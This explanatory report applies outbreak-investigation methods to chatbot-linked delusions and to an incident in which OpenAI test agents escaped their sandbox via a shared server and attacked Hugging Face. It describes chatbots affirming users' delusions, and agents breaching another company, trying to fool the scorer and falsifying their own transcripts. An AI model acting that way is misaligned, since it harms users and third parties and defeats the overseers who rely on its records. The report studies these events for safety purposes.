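The same patient may also appear in several sources. The Human Line Project supplied the accounts for one study and some of the chat logs for another, and anyone who contacted the group could also have spoken to a journalist or a lawyer. The group removed names before it shared the accounts, which protects privacy but makes duplicates very hard to spot.

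### What the lawsuits allege

Some of the most detailed allegations come from people suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In March 2026, for example, a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman alleged that prolonged use of ChatGPT had caused her delusions and other severe psychiatric problems, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

On June 1, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). By then, a group of states was also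 investigating possible harm to users, and OpenAI had received a subpoena (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed suits against OpenAI. Their main allegation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

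OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It said that the version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A low average can include a small number of very heavy users, so it is weak evidence about the people most at risk.

The eight suits overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Iowa's petition also cites earlier suits by parents whose children died (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). An investigator who added up the lawsuits would count some deaths several times. A court could also rule on whether OpenAI misled consumers without determining how many people became ill.

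### What OpenAI's percentages measure

The only published figures for ChatGPT's users as a whole come from OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood), and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users fell into both groups.

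To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measured how often the conversations occurred in real use. The guides are in effect a case definition, although the company applied it to conversations rather than to examined patients.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, a figure that Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) cite in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. At that size, 0.07% is 630,000 people:

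900,000,000 × 0.0007 = 630,000

The same calculation for suicidal planning or intent gives 1.35 million users. These numbers are rough, because OpenAI published the percentages four months before the user count. They are large enough to alarm people, but they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

One reason is that some of those 630,000 people may have been well. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 100 out of every million users really have these symptoms and the company's system detects 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 600 people. The total is 690 per million, or 0.07%, although the true rate is 0.01%. OpenAI's figure could also be too low, because people with psychosis may never mention their beliefs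 to a chatbot. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

Even a perfect count would need a baseline, because some ChatGPT users would have psychotic symptoms even if they didn't use chatbots. An epidemiologist would estimate how many of 900 million similar people would show such signs in an ordinary week without ChatGPT, as investigators did for deaths among the Legionnaires. Nobody has made that estimate for ChatGPT's users. The percentage also covers only one week, so it can't be used to tell whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first. It also includes people whom ChatGPT may have helped, since a user who describes a delusion and is persuaded to see a doctor counts the same as one whose delusion the chatbot encourages.

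OpenAI also reported that its newest model fell short of the company's standards 65% less often in difficult mental health conversations. This figure measures the chatbot's replies, and nobody checked whether users became healthier. The clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI warned that later estimates may not be comparable with these. It could keep them comparable, as CDC did with AIDS figures in 1993, by running the old and new versions of its system on the same week of conversations.

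### Psychiatric records and users' reports

Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and judged that chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of them (Aarhus University's *New research*). According to PsyPost, the search found notes on 126 patients, which two people read, and 11 of the 38 had delusions. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

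Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients, most of whom may never have used a chatbot. A proper attack rate would divide by the number who had used one, but doctors in the region did not routinely ask. Surveys of the general public and of chatbot users suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, but there are hardly any figures for patients, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

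The 38 cases are probably an undercount, since a case was counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and staff wrote it down. The number of such notes rose over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

The researchers stress that they have not shown that chatbots caused the harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the study in its incident monitor without this caution. The partly AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), records the whole study as a single event and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and suicides.

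In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They could cite only one earlier analysis of how often the problem occurs, the one from Denmark. Any review of records depends on what clinicians thought to ask and write down.

Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists and researchers in London, instead used accounts sent to the Human Line Project. After removing duplicates and forms with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinically trained raters read each account and recorded what it contained.

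The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). In about half of those, the chatbot had supported the person's beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. The consequences included hospital admission for 39 people, job loss for 31, and death by suicide for four.

These accounts are useful for describing the problem but not for measuring how common it is, because everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Nobody checked the diagnoses. The answers also depended heavily on who gave them. Relatives and others reported isolation in 84% of cases, while 31% of people writing about themselves reported it. Delusions may have kept some users from recognising what had happened to them, or families may have reported only the worst cases.

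ChatGPT was involved in 68% of the accounts, but the form may have affected this figure. The version for relatives named only ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, and anyone reporting another chatbot had to choose "Other" and type it in. ChatGPT is also the most popular chatbot, so its share of the reports is not evidence that it is more dangerous than the others.

Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, leaving out logs that showed no sign of delusions. This is reasonable for studying how such conversations develop, but to learn which features of the conversations are dangerous, the researchers would also need logs from heavy users who stayed well. The lung-fluid study of EVALI had a similar gap.

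### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

This evidence is compatible with at least three explanations. Chatbots may cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, they may make an existing illness worse, or people who are already becoming ill may use them more.

People who think chatbots can cause the illness point to patients with no earlier diagnosis. In 83 of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied (45%), the harm appeared to be a first episode of mental illness. However, agreement between the raters on this point was only modestly better than chance. About a third of all the accounts mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but this share may be too low because the form for relatives did not ask about one. Among people writing about themselves, the share was 55%.

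The Danish study better supports the second explanation, that chatbots worsen existing illness. But everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient, so the researchers were unlikely to find illness in people who had previously been healthy.

The third explanation is plausible because people in the early stages of psychosis looked up their strange experiences on search engines before chatbots existed, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes. Someone who is sleeping badly and avoiding friends also has more time to talk to a chatbot at night. Delusions have long incorporated new technology, so a patient's belief that ChatGPT is conscious does not prove that ChatGPT started the illness.

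Different explanations can also apply to different patients, or several can combine in the same patient. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. If so, chatbots could be dangerous to a few people even though they are harmless to most.

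To separate the explanations, researchers need to know what happened before the first symptoms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on testing chatbots for mental health risks, describes users drifting into delusions over days or weeks, so researchers who interview someone only once, afterwards, could easily get the order of events wrong. The best design would follow a group of people from before anyone fell ill, with regular assessments by clinicians who don't know how much each person uses chatbots. New psychosis is rare, so the group would have to be very large.

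A case-control study would be cheaper. Researchers could find people treated for a first episode of psychosis and choose controls of the same age, sex, area and psychiatric history. With everyone's permission, they could then obtain their chatbot records for the previous year. A second group of patients, with long-standing illness, could be used to study relapses. The three explanations predict different results:

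| Explanation | Chatbot use before the first symptoms | If the company makes the chatbot less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause the illness | Heavier among future patients than among controls | Fewer first episodes |
| Chatbots worsen existing illness | About the same in both groups, but heavier before relapses | Fewer relapses, but as many first episodes |
| People who are becoming ill use chatbots more | About the same until symptoms begin, then heavier among patients | No change in how many people fall ill |

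The researchers would need the company to supply the text, time and length of each conversation, the version of the model that replied, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. To calculate rates, they would also need the number of people using each version each week, by age and region. Hospitals have none of this information, and patients can supply only some of it.

Even then, heavy users might differ from other people in ways the researchers had not measured. Loneliness, for instance, could lead to both heavy use and illness. The last column of the table is therefore especially valuable, because when a company changes its model, it changes the exposure of lonely and sociable users alike.

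### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. It acknowledged that the new version was excessively sycophantic and withdrew it within days. Users had not chosen the update, so those who received it were presumably no more prone to psychosis than they had been the week before.

Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. They mention the GPT-4o update as a possible factor but note that the number of users was also rising. That April, OpenAI also began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a usable date, and because the form opened in August 2025, people may have been more likely to report recent harm than older harm.

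The sycophantic version was available for only a few days, so on its own it should have produced a short burst of cases, perhaps after a delay. The memory feature remained available, so any effect could have continued for months. The long spread of dates fits the memory feature or the growth in users better than it fits the withdrawn update, but 86 self-reported dates are too few to tell.

OpenAI's records could support a much better test. If some accounts received the update earlier than others, researchers could compare the two groups over the same weeks, which would remove the effects of publicity and the season. Suppose each group had a million people, and hospitals later admitted 60 people with new psychosis from the group that received the update early and 40 from the other. The relative risk would be 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.2, so even with two million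 people, researchers could barely distinguish a 50% increase from chance. Only OpenAI knows which accounts had which version, and someone would have to link those accounts to medical records without exposing people's conversations.

### A working case definition

Health agencies could start counting cases before anyone does such a study. The draft definition below, dated December 2026, has tiers like those in the EVALI case definition and covers delusions and mania.

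| Criterion | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | The person, a relative or a clinician reports new or clearly worse delusions or mania | A clinician has examined the person and found delusions or mania | Same as probable, and a second clinician who has not seen the chat logs agrees |
| Exposure | Any use of any AI chatbot in the 90 days before the change | Same | Same, with dated chat logs or account records |
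| Order of events | Not required | The person or a relative says that the use began or increased before the change | Dated records show that it did |
| Other explanations | Not required | Doctors have considered drugs, physical illness and missed medication, and one of these may have contributed | Tests and medical records show no other adequate explanation for the change |

A confirmed case would be an illness that followed chatbot use and had no other obvious explanation, but this would not prove that the chatbot caused it. Each row of the line list would also record whether the illness was new or an existing one that got worse, because the explanations differ on which of these happens.

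The definition leaves out whether the chatbot agreed with the person's beliefs, because sycophancy is the suspected cause. It names no company for the same reason. To test whether chatbots cause psychosis at all, a researcher would also have to drop the exposure criterion and compare chatbot use in people with and without psychosis.

Self-harm needs a separate case definition from delusions. The raters working with Morrin and colleagues agreed about deaths by suicide in every account, but about delusions in only 71%. Hospital and death records can establish what happened in most cases of self-harm. The chatbot's role is much harder to establish, since suicide usually has several causes and the person may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in distress. A line list should therefore include every case of self-harm with recent chatbot use, whatever the chatbot wrote, and record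 its replies in a separate column.

Three published cases of psychosis show problems with the draft definition. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. After six weeks his symptoms had improved only a little, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. He cannot be a case of new illness, because the diagnosis came before the heavy use. He could be a suspected case of worsening, but the draft requires a change for the worse, and a failure to recover is hard to date. A strict definition would therefore exclude him even if the chatbot did keep him ill.

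*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In his chat logs, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. But drugs had brought on the mania, so he could be at most a probable case, and only if he was using the chatbot before he became ill. An investigator who studied only confirmed cases would miss these logs, even though they are stronger evidence of harmful replies than many accounts from people whose illness has no other explanation.

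Under the draft case definition, the 13-year-old girl described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) is a probable case, not a confirmed one, until tests rule out a physical cause. Her chat log ran to thousands of messages and began three months before she reached hospital. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she later developed delusions of grandeur. But she also had a slight fever, cold symptoms and intermittent confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, and her doctors arranged extensive tests.

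She had also not slept for a week. Lack of sleep can bring on psychosis, so a strict reader of the definition might treat it as another explanation and exclude her. But if talking to the chatbot kept her awake, the lost sleep would be how the chatbot harmed her. The times of her messages could help show whether the chatbot use or the sleeplessness came first. Her parents had found the chat log when they confiscated her phone. If an adult patient refused to hand over a phone or had deleted the conversations, doctors would have to ask the company for the log.

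## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: an outside investigation on the company's terms

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts of its agents, which had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Doctors studying chatbot delusions rarely get this kind of record. The researchers worked for two non-profits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They could study only the dates OpenAI set and the questions it agreed to, and OpenAI could remove anything from their report that was not already public.

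### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments with no direct internet access and meant to keep them apart from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal server. From July 8, agents used this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they got into part of Hugging Face's systems, where OpenAI later reported that they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

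Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. They found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts among the agents' files, so on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed this sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, in a statement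 that credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' heavy use took the server down, and the security team then found that an intruder had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7, but the leaders handling the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Surveillance failed because several people had seen part of the problem and nobody had put their reports together.

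### The terms of the investigation

After the disclosure, other companies pressed OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish a technical report once its review was complete. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details so that the whole industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI instead invited a small team to investigate. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists its members as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

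On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out in full. In short, they were:

1. Which models took part, and were they for testing only?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
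6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three topics that METR had included in a general proposal for such investigations, published the day before: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior had arisen in training and could be corrected. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. A health department that accepted similar limits could describe an outbreak in detail but could not look for its source or check whether the control measures were working.

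The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They were free to publish the terms of the arrangement. According to a notice at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

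OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the shared server on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. These dates left out the first messages between agents, in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The researchers also saw only one transcript from before July 6 and none of the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI said it had erased those messages by rebuilding the server, but it also reported that it had preserved the old server's storage, so some of them may still exist.

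### Who counted as a participant

Two searches served the purpose of a case definition, though METR and Redwood did not write a formal one. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the location of the main message board and found 1,196 that mentioned it, which is the basis for the figure of roughly 1,200 agents on the board. The researchers then had an AI model search all the transcripts they had for attacks on Hugging Face or activity that clearly helped with them, such as looking for leaked passwords. It identified about 700 agents.

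That second definition is loose, because an agent that looked for passwords and found none counts the same as one that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A tiered definition, like the one for EVALI, would have let the researchers report separately how many agents had helped, how many had used stolen credentials and how many had got into the servers.

Dividing 700 by 1,200 suggests that 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. This understates the attack rate, because some agents had stopped running before the attack began and could not have joined it. METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them took part.

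OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests but had the exact number removed from the report, saying it was confidential business information. The share of agents that found the board would be about 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 2% if there were 60,000. Another company would need the exact number to estimate how likely its own agents are to do the same.

Without it, the two models involved are also hard to compare. About 95% of the participating agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, so it may well have been more likely to attack. But it could also have accounted for most of the participants because OpenAI ran more copies of it. The same problem arises with ChatGPT's share of the delusion reports.

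Finding participants through the message board also made contact with it part of the case definition, which causes the same problem as including the hotel did in Philadelphia. The search might have missed an agent that broke into Hugging Face on its own. To test the board's effect, an investigator could compare agents that found it with agents that did not, keeping the model, task and time limit the same. OpenAI's records should make this comparison possible, but METR and Redwood received almost no transcripts from agents that never found the board.

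### Checking for missing cases

METR and Redwood had a good way to find out how much they were missing, because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board, left out fragments of files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for where each message was written. Epidemiologists do a similar check when they look for names from death certificates among the reported cases of a disease.

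On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, followed by about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit the researchers ran their check on these transcripts and got poor results. OpenAI got a similar result when it repeated the check on a larger sample.

| Transcripts searched | Who checked | Messages | Traced to an agent in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
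| About 285 | METR and Redwood | 15 about the attack | 3 (OpenAI later found 6) |
| About 285 | OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | About 25% |
| About 1,300 | METR and Redwood | 100 on any subject | 99, of which 93 to the exact action |

OpenAI concluded that the researchers had been working with roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited them back for a third visit and gave them the 1,196 transcripts from the search for the board's location, some of which they already had. This time they could trace all but one of the sampled messages to an agent.

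METR estimates that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. With 99 successes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the estimate is reasonable but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. Many transcripts also have gaps, and METR estimates that they record a little over 90% of activity. The check cannot detect agents that communicated only through other channels. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the shared server were on the main board, and both teams found some agents exchanging files through outside services.

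The extra data changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, the report would have omitted this.

The investigation nearly went ahead with the smaller set. After the first visit, the researchers proposed a broader search but offered to publish without one if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to publish sooner. It provided the fuller set after the researchers submitted a second draft, in which they warned that they were probably missing most of the activity.

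### The attack over four days

To chart the attack, the researchers needed the time of each action, but the transcripts gave only rough start and end times. They estimated the rest from moments when an agent had checked a clock or received a dated reply from a website. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the times on either side. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

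The main board began late on July 8, Universal Time, when an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At first they discussed how to complete or cheat on their tasks. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

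An epidemiologist would ask whether a rise like this came from a common source or from spread between individuals. There was clearly some spread, since METR found that 9 of the 30 agents it sampled had received work traceable to one coordinating agent. But OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, which would have increased the number of attackers even if each agent's chance of joining had stayed the same. The rise in the share of agents taking part is therefore better evidence of spread than the rise in the number of attackers.

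At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. METR thinks an unknown outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Much of the fall in attack activity happened because fewer agents were running, though on a chart it could look like the result of Hugging Face's defences.

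### Why the agents joined

On July 21 OpenAI stated that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded otherwise. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

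In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The researchers looked for evidence of motive in the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They had an AI model label the reasons that appeared there, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
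| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to settle the question. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, but METR notes that these motives were often hard to tell apart. The researchers also had no time to check the labels carefully. The order of events is stronger evidence, because an agent that can already produce the right answer has little reason to steal it.

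The analysis also lacks a comparison group. A small minority of agents on the board did not join, and if they were just as interested in the scorer, that interest cannot explain why the others joined. The 100 agents also joined hours after another agent had found a way in, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack.

Many agents wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. The researchers also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had considered it.

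For the seventh question, on the design of the test, the best figures come from OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the other 700:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This assumes that OpenAI assigned each task about equally often. Even if it did not, the association is probably too strong to be due to chance. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to use the board, but this is harder to interpret because an agent that runs longer also has more time to come across the board.

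OpenAI could settle more of this by running the same model on ExploitGym without the unsolved tasks, or with a clear way to report that a task is broken, and seeing whether it still tried to escape. METR and Redwood could not run this experiment because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Shutting down and encrypting a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible control measure, but it prevented the investigators from testing their hypotheses on the model.

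### Falsified records and unreliable readers

METR and Redwood had to allow for agents that had altered the records of their own actions, much as investigators of the vaping injuries had to allow for patients who denied using THC. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, differed in places from what the agent had actually done. At least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

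All the falsification that the researchers found was small and easy to spot, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. METR cannot rule out more skilful falsification that the researchers missed, but thinks it unlikely because they would expect to have seen some intermediate cases too. Agents could also have altered the messages on the board without the researchers noticing. OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system that ran the board, and the researchers did not see transcripts from that day.

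OpenAI reported that no attempt it had observed to manipulate these records had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR reported altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different set of logs, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. It matters because OpenAI plans to rely heavily on automatic monitoring to detect the next incident.

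Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote a summary that did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

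GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR acknowledges that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that the researchers might not have noticed if it had lied. They could have reduced this risk by having a different company's model repeat some of the searches, but the transcripts were on OpenAI's premises and the free credits were for OpenAI's models. Counts from a simple text search, such as the 1,196 transcripts, are therefore more reliable than findings that depend on a model's judgment, such as the 700 attackers or the list of motives.

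### What OpenAI reported on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, at the same time as METR and Redwood. Much of it covers what the outside team could not examine. OpenAI traces the first message between agents to May 12, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes been rewarded in training for getting around the limits of their environment, which made them more likely to do it again. Both this behavior and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks the communication began because it had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks.

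This is a plausible source for the outbreak, and investigators need findings like it to prevent another. But the finding depends on a training run that OpenAI chose and on AI monitors that the company had adjusted, with hindsight, to recognise this behavior. METR and Redwood did not see the report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claims about prevention. The company calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A system that engineers have improved in response to an incident is likely to do well when tested on it. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary, and nobody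 outside the company has reported repeating it.

The technical report concedes that some missed early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers published the same day, says they "should have".

The company also continued to describe agents looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, although the summary also states that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The two investigations also differ on smaller facts. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14.

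Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's account contains more technical evidence. METR confirms that the instructions told agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else, but it does not quote the instructions.

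### Was the investigation independent?

The objection to calling this investigation independent is that OpenAI controlled too much of it. The company chose the period to be studied, had to approve the questions, assembled the data, supplied the AI that analysed them and had the final edit. It removed the number of agents and details of how it had trained the research model. It also limited the researchers to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had included more than 100.

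METR and Redwood also had reason to be gentle. They explain in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been different.

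In their defence, the researchers argue that bringing in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, tripled the length of the visit and answered their questions during a busy period. METR calls this "an excellent precedent". OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and if the researchers had insisted on stricter terms, they might have got nothing.

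The report's contents also suggest that OpenAI did not dictate the findings. The report contradicts the company's first explanation of the motive, reveals that agents had falsified records, and describes how incomplete the first sets of transcripts were. Its account of what the agents did between July 7 and 13 is credible, mainly because the researchers measured the gaps in their evidence and published the results.

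The terms did more damage by preventing anyone outside OpenAI from investigating some questions at all. The public has only the company's word on what caused the behavior, whether similar incidents occurred, and how good the repairs are. The precedent is also less reassuring than METR suggests, because another company could copy the restrictions as easily as the openness. A company with more to hide could choose narrower dates or invite nobody. If investigations depend on an invitation, the incidents outsiders examine will be unrepresentative, like the patients who come forward on their own at the start of an outbreak.

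Another team also can't easily check the work, because OpenAI still holds the Hugging Face transcripts and anyone who wants to repeat the analysis will need the company's permission. By contrast, CDC kept its samples from Philadelphia, and scientists were still learning from them 40 years later.

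## Anthropic's search for unreported cases in its own records

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents involving its own Claude models, a step that outbreak investigators call case finding. The nurses who toured Pennsylvania's hospitals in 1976 had to ask for their information, but Anthropic already held the transcripts of its tests and could use AI to read them.

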